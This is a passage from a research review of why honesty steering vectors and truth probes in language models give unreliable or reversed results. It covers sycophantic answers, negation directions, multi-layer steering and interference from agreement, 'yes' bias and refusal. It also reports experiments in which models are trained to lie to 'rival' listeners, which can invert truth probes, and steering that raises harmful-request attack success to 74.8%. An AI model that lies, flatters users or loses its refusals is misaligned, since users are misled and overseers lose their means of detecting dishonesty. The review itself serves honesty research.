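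These figures do not necessarily conflict with the spectrum study's 0.55, because the two studies measured activations at different points. Pandey took activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied, and averaged over prompts whether or not the model then gave in. The spectrum study averaged activations over the reply itself, in cases where the model had given in. A model could represent the user's error in much the same way as any other false statement, but represent its own agreement differently. Pandey's results support a shared direction for detecting the user's error, but they do not show that the same direction marks the model's reply as a lie, or that the model had detected the error when it agreed.

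### How post-training changes the geometry

The separation between sycophancy and other kinds of truth may arise partly from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a chat assistant. The spectrum study compared chat models with their base models. In two Llama and two Qwen models, the base version's probes transferred better between sycophantic lies and the types of truth than the chat version's did. The researchers suggest that this shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In the Qwen models, however, the directions moved apart only when the researchers used a more strongly regularised probe, with a larger penalty on its weights. The two changes also occur together, but the comparison does not show that the altered geometry causes the sycophancy.

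Later changes to a chat model can leave its geometry largely unchanged. Pandey trained two models against sycophancy, reducing it by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but the AUROC of transfer between sycophancy and false statements changed by less than 0.026. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophantic agreement from 39% to 3.5%, while the share of common heads fell only from 79% to 71%. These results suggest that a change in how often a model gives in to users is poor evidence of a change in how it represents truth. They do not contradict the spectrum study, which compared models before and after they became assistants.

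### Whether sycophancy is lying

The case for a separate sycophancy direction assumes that sycophantic answers are lies. A sycophantic answer is a lie if the model still believes its original answer. But a user's opinion can also be evidence, and if it changes the model's belief, the new answer is honest, even if it is wrong.

The expert biographies in the spectrum study make this a real possibility. Suppose a model gives option A a 50% chance of being right, D a 20% chance, and the other two options 15% each. A professor who is right 80% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name any wrong option, chooses D. By Bayes' theorem, D now has a 75% chance of being right and A only 16%. A model that reasoned this way would sincerely switch to D, but the study would label its answer a lie. This could happen even under the filter that required the model to give its original answer a probability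 above 50%, if A started just above that threshold.

Llama-70B gave in less often when it was more confident. This would be expected if it were updating its beliefs, but also if confidence helped it resist social pressure, so the pattern does not decide between the two explanations. Results were similar when only questions the model had originally answered correctly were kept, but this does not rule out belief updating, because an expert's mistaken opinion can also change a correct belief.

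In other experiments, a sincere change of mind is less likely. A user's opinion is not good evidence that 18 − 12 = 5, and a model that knows the answer but agrees anyway is at least saying something it would deny when asked neutrally. Even for these cases, Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. The challenge "are you sure?" is an intermediate case, because it gives no reason for doubt but may suggest that there is one. The wording of a reply is also a poor guide to whether the model has changed its mind. In one example from Genadi and colleagues, the steered model apologises for its first answer and then repeats it.

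If many of the answers labelled as lies are sincere changes of mind, a truth probe should score them like honest answers, so the probe's AUROC of 0.55 is not evidence of a second honesty direction. An honesty vector should also leave these answers unchanged, but an experimenter who counted them as lies would record that steering worked in one context and failed in another.

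## Third explanation: nonlinear or layer-distributed representations

The first two explanations share an assumption. Whether a model has one honesty direction or a different one for each context, some fixed vector should make it more honest within any one context. There may be no such vector. Honesty might need more than one coordinate, it might lie on a curved surface, or the model might compute it gradually over many layers. These possibilities predict different failures:

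| Hypothesis | What a fixed vector should do |
|---|---|
| Several dimensions | Work on some kinds of input and fail or reverse on others, unless it points along a dimension that means the same thing for all of them |
| Curved surface | Push many inputs the wrong way, however well experimenters estimate it, because the right push depends on position |
| Spread over layers | Do little at any single layer, but more when added at several |

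Only the curved surface is nonlinear in the ordinary sense.

### A truth direction that flips under negation

The best-studied case of several dimensions concerns negation. A probe trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", can rank false negated statements above true ones. *Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, places true affirmative statements on the same side as false negated ones.

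Suppose an activation's first number is its position along t_G and its second is its position along t_P:

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 3) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

The difference of means for affirmative statements is (2, 3), which ranks the negated statements backwards. For negated statements it is (2, −3). The average of the two is (2, 0), which ranks all four correctly.

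*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports this pattern in a small Qwen model. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The affirmative and negated differences had a cosine similarity of −0.415, close to the example's −0.38.

A second dimension of this kind is compatible with a single truth direction, since t_G separates true from false by itself. Even Bürger and colleagues' detector is linear. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as projecting an activation onto a truth direction and a polarity direction, then taking a weighted sum of the two results. A weighted sum of two projections is a projection onto one combined direction.

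The second dimension could reverse the effect of steering. Adding (2, 3) to the false negated statement at (−1, 1.5) moves it to (1, 4.5). Its first coordinate now matches a true statement, but its second has moved further towards "false" for a negated one. Steering works if later layers use the first coordinate and backfires if they use the second. The vector (2, 0) avoids this conflict. Marks and Tegmark's vector was of this kind because they computed it from statements about cities together with their negations.

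Balanced data are not enough if the extraction method is unsuitable. Zou and colleagues' method keeps the axis along which paired differences vary most. In the example, that axis is t_P, because the differences (2, 3) and (2, −3) are larger in the second number. When Vicidomini applied a similar method to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, the main axis had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Steering along this axis could help with one kind of statement and do harm with the other.

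### A stage in the middle of the network

The balance between the two directions changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fits probes at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classifies new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. On the negated versions, its AUROC is close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but probes in the middle layers begin to classify them well.

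At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the variance related to truth, and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explains more than t_P. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, the cosine between the affirmative and negated differences is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or about −0.6, at layer 7. It is 0 at layer 12 and positive later, so the shift from t_P to t_G accounts for both the inverted probes and their recovery. The paper concludes that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage and is not a universal property of how models represent truth.

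A vector computed from affirmative statements might therefore reverse on negated ones at layer 7 and work on both at layer 16. The paper only reads activations, so it did not test this. The transition also seems less clear-cut in some models. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on more complex ones, including those joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of a probe that took polarity into account levelled off from layer 21, but that of ordinary logistic regression kept fluctuating from layer to layer.

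The truth of arithmetic statements becomes readable at later layers than the truth of simple factual statements. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an AUROC of only about 0.65. By layer 25, a probe trained on such sums could classify simple factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. An experimenter who steered at layer 12 might correct the model's answers about facts but not about sums, and conclude that the two have separate directions, when the model had not finished computing the sums by that layer.

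Some tasks still have different truth directions in deeper layers. At layer 25, a probe trained to judge statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so a probe could read their truth, but along a different direction.

Instructions also change the directions. The paper compares plain statements with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple factual statements, probes trained on the two formats were almost perpendicular, and at some layers a probe trained on plain statements did much worse on statements with the question. Probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned. The questions also helped truth directions generalise. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts in the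 plain format, but scored 0.96 when both included a question.

Both the question and "Answer:" seem to contribute to the change in geometry. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those from plain statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with nonsense or with "Read the following sentence", the directions moved less and transfer did not improve. This may be because the model evaluates whether the statement is true only when it has to answer. An activation at that point may also encode the upcoming "yes" or "no", which is easy to mistake for truth. In either case, a vector from plain statements may be a poor choice for steering answers to questions.

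### What extra dimensions prove

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions that each control a model's verdicts. They gave Qwen and Gemma models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. An optimiser then searched for up to five perpendicular directions that met three conditions:

- Adding the direction to a false statement's activations makes the model answer "Yes".
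- Ablating it from a true statement's activations makes the model answer "No".
- The model's replies to unrelated requests stay nearly the same.

A cone is the set of all mixtures of these directions in which no weight is negative. The researchers tested 64 random mixtures from each cone. The table gives the answer-switching rate, the percentage of truthful answers that became untruthful after ablation, for cones with one to five dimensions:

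| Dimensions | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 45.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 | 53.7 | 100 |
| Four | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 43.1 | 98.6 |
| Five | 65.3 | 100 | 100 | 27.1 | 97.3 |

A single direction already switched 98.6% to 100% of answers, so adding dimensions could hardly improve the result. In the two smallest models, it made the intervention much less reliable. In the three larger models, mixtures of five directions still switched at least 97% of answers. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that truth has a richer structure than one direction.

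A cone of working steering vectors can exist even if only one direction matters. Suppose the answer depends on a single direction g. We can always choose five mutually perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with g. Every mixture in their cone then has a cosine with g at least that large, so adding any of them strongly enough would change the answer.

The ablation results are harder to explain this way, because ablating one of the five directions would remove only a fifth of the component along g. However, Yu and colleagues deleted each direction's whole component, including any part that is the same for true and false statements. Deleting a constant part is equivalent to adding a constant vector, and a vector that just pushed the model towards "No" would have met the optimiser's objective. Their method does not find a cone for every concept, since they failed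 to find a meaningful one for sentiment.

Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the difference of means. In Gemma 9B, the first direction in each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, while the others had cosines of around a billionth. Even random directions are rarely that close to perpendicular, so these values almost certainly come from a constraint in the procedure. They are not evidence that the model has further truth directions unrelated to the usual one. Yu and colleagues say that their findings do not necessarily prove that truth is nonlinear.

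Researchers can also easily overcount dimensions when they compare probes. On a mixture of TruthfulQA and another dataset, Vicidomini found that the main axis of the paired differences had an AUROC of 0.638, while logistic regression reached 0.841. On 45 pairs of familiar facts, the two were much closer, at 0.938 and 0.989. Both methods score activations along a single direction, so the larger gap shows that the main axis was a poor choice of direction for the mixed data. It doesn't establish how many dimensions truth occupies, although Vicidomini concludes that truth occupies more when the material is mixed or the model knows less about it.

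*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compares two versions of each of five models, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. Zolfaghari calculated the activations' effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions their variation is spread across. The rank fell to about 1.06 in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed between about 60 and 234 in two Gemma models. Zolfaghari sees this contrast as a reason to doubt that all architectures share one kind of honesty direction.

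The calculation pooled the activations of both versions, so it measured everything that varied between answers, including their topics. If honesty adds a variance of 1 along one coordinate and an unrelated coordinate has a variance of 10,000, the effective rank is close to 1 because of the unrelated coordinate. Conversely, honesty could occupy just one of Gemma's 200 dimensions. A more relevant measurement would be the rank of the differences between honest and dishonest answers to the same questions.

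The study's other tests suggest that its direction was not a general one for honesty. On reworded questions, its AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Probes could also distinguish almost perfectly between two versions of a model fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, so they can detect differences caused by fine-tuning itself. Steering was inconclusive. Adding a vector as long as Llama's average activation raised the share of wrong answers from 53% to 80% in the dishonest direction and to 78% in the honest one, and most of the steered replies that Zolfaghari inspected were meaningless repetition.

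### Whether the right push depends on position

If activations lie on a curved surface, the average steering vector can be wrong for every input, even when it is estimated perfectly. Suppose that becoming honest means moving a quarter of the way anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. An activation at (1, 0) must then move by (−1, 1), and one at (0, 1) by (−1, −1). The average of these two vectors is (−1, 0), which takes the first activation to the centre of the circle and the second to (−1, 1). Both miss their targets and leave the circle.

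Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, designed a steering method for surfaces like this. It maps activations into a space of polynomial features, where a curve can become a straight line, adds a fixed push there and maps the result back. The push on the original activation therefore varies with its position. The table shows the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matched each trait:

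| Model and method | Power-seeking | Self-awareness | Wealth-seeking | Corrigibility (accepting correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary steering | 16 | 14 | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering | 47 | 24 | 28 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary steering | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering | 14.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 | 93.4 |

The results for free text were less favourable to the curved method. In Llama, it raised a judge's rating of rudeness by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for ordinary steering, though in Phi it raised the rating by 100 points, compared with 61. The study did not test honesty, and it reports only overall effects, so it does not show whether curved steering had the opposite of its intended effect on fewer inputs.

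Raval and colleagues' evidence that activations lie on a curved surface is also ambiguous. They trained neural networks to describe the activations with a few coordinates, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points on the resulting surface by the straight-line distance between the points' coordinates. They treat a ratio far from 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But a flat surface also gives a ratio of 2 everywhere if its coordinates are on half the scale of the activations.

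They also divided the corrigibility examples in Llama into clusters and found that the best vector for each cluster differed considerably from the overall one. Corrigibility was the only trait in the table on which ordinary steering did better in that model. Separate context-specific directions would also produce clusters that need different vectors. Even on a flat surface, the best steering vector can vary between inputs, because later layers can respond differently to the same vector.

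Tests on truth have found little sign of curvature so far. Vicidomini had suggested that falsehood rotates activations, which would make the angle informative. On familiar facts, a score based on the angle had an AUROC of 0.928, slightly below the 0.938 of a single straight axis, and Vicidomini withdrew the idea. Azizian and colleagues' more flexible classifier also failed to beat a linear probe when predicting correct answers on a new task. These experiments concern truth and correctness, so honesty could still have a curved representation.

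### Disagreement among training examples

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun argues for nonlinearity partly from the agreement among training examples, which is the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Datasets that steered reliably had higher agreement. They also had higher separation, which is the distance between the average scores of the positive and negative examples along the vector, divided by their typical standard deviation.

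The lengths of the differences show how much they disagree. In the most steerable datasets, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, their average cosine with the vector is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second. Very different structures can produce a cosine of 0.25:

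| Structure | What would give an average cosine of 0.25 |
|---|---|
| One direction with noise | Noise whose total variance is 15 times the squared length of the true difference |
| Several directions | 16 equally common, perpendicular directions |
| One direction plus a feature that changes sign between pairs | A feature 3.9 times as long as the true difference |
| Curved surface | Differences that lie at about 76° to their average |

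Low agreement therefore does not prove that a representation is nonlinear. A feature could realistically change sign in these datasets. Braun recorded the activations at the answer itself, such as "A" or "B", and the letter that matched the trait varied from pair to pair. The difference between the two letters would reverse whenever the matching letter changed, which would lower the agreement but largely cancel out of the average. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, which is linear, behaves the same way when a dataset mixes affirmative and negated statements.

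Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the experiment's design. Averaging differences that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and Braun added each vector without rescaling it, so the datasets with low agreement were also steered less strongly. This could explain their smaller effects but not their reversals, since shortening a small steering vector does not change the sign of its effect.

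Braun compared types of training prompts and found that the differences agreed much more closely when the prompts contained an instruction to show or avoid the trait and did not end with an answer. On most datasets, vectors from just ten of these pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. Despite this closer agreement, the vectors steered no more reliably than the others. Braun infers that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the trait, whatever the prompt. However, even if the representation were perfectly linear, steering could remain uneven across all training prompts because the gain differs between test inputs. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlations and do not establish a cause.

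In the thesis, the two groups in a dataset that steered poorly overlapped along the difference of means, but a linear classifier separated them completely. This separation is not evidence for linear representations, because Braun plotted the same 1,000 activations that the classifier had been fitted to. A linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

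### Steering at many layers

If a model computes honesty over many layers, steering at one layer may come before the relevant computation, or later layers may undo its effect. Vicidomini found a possible mechanism for this undoing. In the block after the one where truth was easiest to read, the output of the feed-forward component, which processes each token separately, tended to point against the truth direction. Removing the part of that output along the truth direction made truth easier to read in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing. These tests used unsteered models, so they do not show that the component would cancel a steering vector.

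Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tested steering at many layers on the MASK benchmark. They computed a separate honesty vector for each layer, using the main axis of the differences between honest and dishonest examples. They then added all the vectors at once, with a strength at layer ℓ of

α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)²/2σ²)

This bell-shaped curve peaks at layer μ, near the middle of the model, and σ sets its width. The researchers compared this method with adding a vector at one layer, and tuned both on a quarter of the benchmark.

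According to the paper's abstract, the bell-shaped method beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models, although its conclusion counts only five wins over single-layer steering. Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. In two Qwen models, single-layer steering made the model less honest overall, while steering at many layers made it more honest. Mistral was the exception:

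| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

The distribution of steering strength across layers also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the bell-shaped distribution did better than three alternatives with the same total strength: a random allocation, uniform strength across all layers, and uniform strength within a band around the best single layer.

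These results show that a failure at one layer can be a poor guide to what steering can achieve, but they could occur even if honesty is not spread over layers. Each addition stays in the residual stream unless a later layer counteracts it, so similar vectors added at neighbouring layers accumulate. If σ were 4, the strengths would sum to about 10, and the push at late layers would build up in small steps to as much as ten times the largest single addition. Steering at many layers might therefore work better simply because it pushes gradually along one direction that the layers share. The tests with equal total strength do not rule this out, because each allocation delivers its push at a different rate.

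Góral and colleagues report averages for whole models, so it is unknown whether steering at many layers had the reverse effect on fewer prompts than steering at one layer. Their method adds a fixed vector at each layer, regardless of the input. In the two Qwen models where steering at one layer had backfired, adding these vectors at more layers raised the average score above its unsteered level without any correction for curvature.

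## Fourth explanation: interference from correlated features

A steering vector can also fail because of interference, meaning any effect of steering that comes from other features mixed into the vector. If the honest examples are also more agreeable than the dishonest ones, the difference of means includes some agreeableness, and steering with it makes the model more agreeable as well as more honest. Whether the added agreeableness helps or does harm depends on whether the user is right.

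More examples of the same kind will average out sampling noise, but not interference or the bias of a narrow dataset. Even ideal data may not remove interference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls two features entangled if their directions are not perpendicular, because moving the activation along one then also moves it along the other. If honesty and agreement are entangled, even an exact honesty vector will change agreement.

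### Reversals with one honesty direction

Suppose that the honesty direction d and another feature's direction u are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the estimated vector is

v = 0.6d + 0.8u

This vector also has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Let honesty have a gain of 1 on every input, and let g be the other feature's gain. Steering at strength 2 then changes the log-odds by

2(0.6 × 1 + 0.8g) = 1.2 + 1.6g

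| Gain of the other feature | Change in log-odds | A 50% chance of honesty becomes |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2.8 | 94% |
| 0 | +1.2 | 77% |
| −1 | −0.4 | 40% |

This model has a single honesty direction with a constant gain, yet steering backfires whenever g is below −0.75. If g is equally often +1 and −1, half the inputs are anti-steerable, although the average change is still +1.2. Steering harder makes the reversals larger, so at strength 4 the change in the last row becomes −0.8.

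Whether interference explains real reversals depends on which features correlate with honesty in practice. The main candidates are agreement, the word "yes", confidence, refusal, and the answer the prompt calls for.

### Agreement with the user

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a vector meant to reduce sycophancy also reduces agreement with true statements. On each of 25 topics, a user stated one position to Llama-3-8B and the opposite position in a separate conversation. For example, the user said that the Earth is flat in one and that it is round in the other. The prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation and asked whether it agreed. On seven topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with both positions, which Buchan counts as sycophancy. The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing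 replies minus the average before agreeing ones.

At strength 2, steering cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also cut agreement with correct factual statements by 14%, from 96%. A test that used only false claims would have missed this side effect, because the model already rejected those claims without steering.

Saturation does not explain the difference between the two reductions, because they still differ in log-odds, with drops of roughly 4.8 and 1.6. Activations before sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, but the vector's projections onto the two subspaces were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. The unequal effects therefore suggest that later layers respond differently to the vector in the two cases, though Buchan notes that the residual stream may hide finer differences between attention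 heads.

The side effect also depended on the prompt. At strength 1, the vector reduced agreement with correct statements by 3% under the casual prompt and by 30%, from 100% to 70%, under a neutral one. Testing only the casual prompt would have underestimated the side effect by a factor of ten.

Buchan computed the vector from agreement and disagreement, so it was bound to contain agreement in general. A vector computed from honest and dishonest answers might contain less of it. The result also comes from only one model, because steering had too little effect on Mistral-7B for a useful comparison.

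*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Steering a Qwen model with sceptic and judge persona vectors reduced its sycophancy, and the model still gave the correct fact in response to all 16 test claims. However, only eight of those claims were true. Zero failures in eight trials is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 31%, so this test could easily miss a side effect as large as the one Buchan found. A conventional sycophancy vector also passed the test.

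### "Yes" and other answer labels

Just as a vector can promote an answer's letter, it can promote the word "yes" without changing the model's judgement. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and computed a difference-of-means direction between correct and incorrect answers. They then steered along it while varying how the model had to reply. Each unit of steering raised the logit of the reply meaning "correct", relative to the one meaning "incorrect", by these amounts:

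| Reply that means "correct" | Reply that means "incorrect" | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2.39 |
| A | B | 1.30 |
| B | A | 0.46 |

Comparing the formats gives a rough estimate of the interference. If the vector's effect on judgement is the same in both letter formats, it equals the average of the two measured effects, 0.88, and a preference for the letter A adds 0.42 in one format and subtracts 0.42 in the other. If judgement also contributes 0.88 in the yes-or-no format, the remaining 1.51, or 63% of the effect, is a push towards "yes". This is only an illustration, because the logits of different words may not respond on the same scale, but a yes-or-no test alone could not have revealed the interference.

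The word "yes" also affects probes. Jang and colleagues' direction had an AUROC of 0.815 when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?" but 0.650 when "correct" became "incorrect". For judgements about whether a response was safe, a probe scored 0.480 after the same change, slightly worse than guessing.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were biased towards "no", whether "no" signalled agreement or disagreement. Steering can still create a "yes" bias on particular questions. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steering barely changed the answers to most unrelated questions, but it produced many more "yes" answers to absurd questions that resembled the one under study. Control questions on unrelated subjects can therefore miss the bias.

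Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show that steering a model toward a label can look like repairing an ability. They gave a small Llama model pairs of statements and asked whether the first entailed or contradicted the second. The model answered "entailment" almost every time. Adding a vector derived from its successes and failures raised accuracy on contradictions from 0% to 100%. But when the researchers applied the same vector to entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because 298 of the 500 answers became "contradiction". On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's logit matched the vector's accuracy.

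The paper states that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, yet it reports perfect accuracy on the full dataset at three lower strengths. Even a vector that only biased the model toward one label could achieve that if the model's scores already separated the two classes and only its threshold was wrong. The experiment concerns logic, not honesty, but an honesty vector could likewise be only a bias toward "no" if the honest answer in its training examples is usually "no".

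### Confidence

Models tend to endorse their correct answers, so a direction for correctness may instead follow the model's own judgement. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers to each of thousands of questions about mathematics and films, kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers, and asked each model whether its answers were correct. Cases where the model misjudges its answer, such as when it endorses a wrong one, help separate correctness from the model's judgement.

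Lu computed a difference-of-means direction from correct and incorrect answers in one subject and tested it on these conflicts in the other. In all eight comparisons, across four models, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher on this direction than correct answers that the model rejected. Lu used only questions on which the model's answers varied and kept only confident self-judgements, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are.

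For an honesty vector, a correlation with the model's judgement of its own answers is less of a problem than it first appears. A model is honest when it gives a wrong answer it endorses and dishonest when it gives a correct answer it rejects, so a direction that tracks this judgement may be closer to honesty than one that tracks correctness.

Confidence could still interfere by changing how often a model answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to rate their confidence in an answer and later to decide whether to give it to a user or abstain. The ratings usually predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction for reported confidence changed how often the model abstained. An honesty vector that lowered confidence could therefore raise a MASK score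 merely by making the model more evasive.

Truth probes detect more than a model's confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares probes with the models' confidence on the half of the questions where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of these confident answers were wrong, the probes' median advantage in AUROC was 0.18 or 0.30, depending on the type of probe. The probes added little on some other datasets, where confident answers were usually right.

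### Refusal

Steering towards truthfulness can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, fine-tuned a small add-on to Llama-3-8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, which gave them a direction for hallucination. They then steered the model away from it:

| Strength of steering | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Successful attacks on AdvBench (harmful requests) |
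|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Mahmoud and colleagues found that some attention heads contribute to both hallucination and refusal, which could explain the trade-off. Strong steering could also weaken refusals through general disruption, and the table does not distinguish between the two causes. In either case, weaker refusals can distort a measure of honesty. A refusal is not a lie, so a model that stops refusing has more opportunities to lie. Steering could therefore increase its number of lies even if each answer it gives is more likely to be honest.

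### The answer the prompt calls for

Jayabahu's secret-bit game gives the clearest case of a companion that training data cannot separate from the truth. In the main experiments, the prompt assigned a new pair of letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a fixed preference for one letter could not explain the answers. But the answer that the game prescribes still matches the secret bit on every ally trial and contradicts it on every rival trial:

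| Listener | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer receive identical labels on ally trials, so they are the same probe. On rival trials, that probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1. Its AUROC of 0.006 for truth in the Gemma model trained to lie is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

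A simple model shows when this inversion happens. Suppose that a bit of 1 adds a vector t to the activation and a bit of 0 subtracts it, and that the prescribed answer does the same with a perpendicular vector a. The difference of means on ally trials points along t + a. A rival trial with a bit of 1 has the activation t − a, which this direction scores as

(t + a)·(t − a) = ‖t‖² − ‖a‖²

A bit of 0 gets the opposite score from a bit of 1, so the probe ranks rival trials correctly if the truth has the longer vector and in reverse if the prescribed answer has the longer one. Lu derives the same rule for correctness and self-judgement. Jayabahu cautions that identical labels do not prove the model has two separate directions, so this is one possible mechanism.

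A probe fitted on allies and rivals together separates the labels. In five training set-ups that produced nearly perfect liars, across three model families, the ally-fitted probe scored between 0 and 0.056 at the final layer, and the mixed probe scored 1.000. The ally-fitted probes did not invert in two other models, where they scored 0.815 and 0.969. Those models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and one was a Llama model that differed from an inverted one only in training step size and batch size. This pattern would make sense if the inverted probes follow the false answer that the model is about to give. The experiments cannot separate that answer from the prescribed one, because the inverted models almost always gave the prescribed answer.

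Fitting a new probe for each condition can cause a related problem. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals and, for each variant, fitted a new probe on the ally trials. The probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had inverted the model's representation. A single probe, fitted under another wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on ally trials.

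Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it, because a frozen probe only tests whether the old direction still works. When Jayabahu moved a frozen mixed probe to a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes reached 1.000, which shows that a working direction existed.

The steering results show how such a correlated feature can affect behaviour. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, steering along the ally-fitted direction made the model more truthful when the bit was 1 (a change of about +0.69 in log-odds) and less truthful when it was 0 (about −0.57). Half the sum of these changes, 0.06, is the effect shared by both cases, and half their difference, 0.63, is a bias towards answering 1. On this rough calculation, the bias was about ten times as large as any general increase in truthfulness. The same calculation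 would reveal answer bias in an honesty vector if the test included both kinds of question.

Mixed fitting gave a more accurate probe but usually a weaker steering vector. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, steering at layer 32 along the ally-fitted direction varied the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93% on trials where the bit was 1, while steering along the mixed direction varied it only from 37% to 52%. At layers 8 and 16, the two directions were almost identical and had similar effects. Much of the ally-fitted vector's effect at layer 32 may therefore have come from the answer rather than the truth. Layer 40 was an exception, since the directions differed most there but neither had much effect.

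The mixed probe's perfect scores still have the weaknesses noted earlier, since the probe had more training examples and may be reading a copy of the prompt. The version where the model must infer the bit partly addresses the worry about copying. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading a computed result. But the model lied to rivals on only some trials, and three attempts to train a selective liar on this version failed.

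### Balancing examples and removing known features

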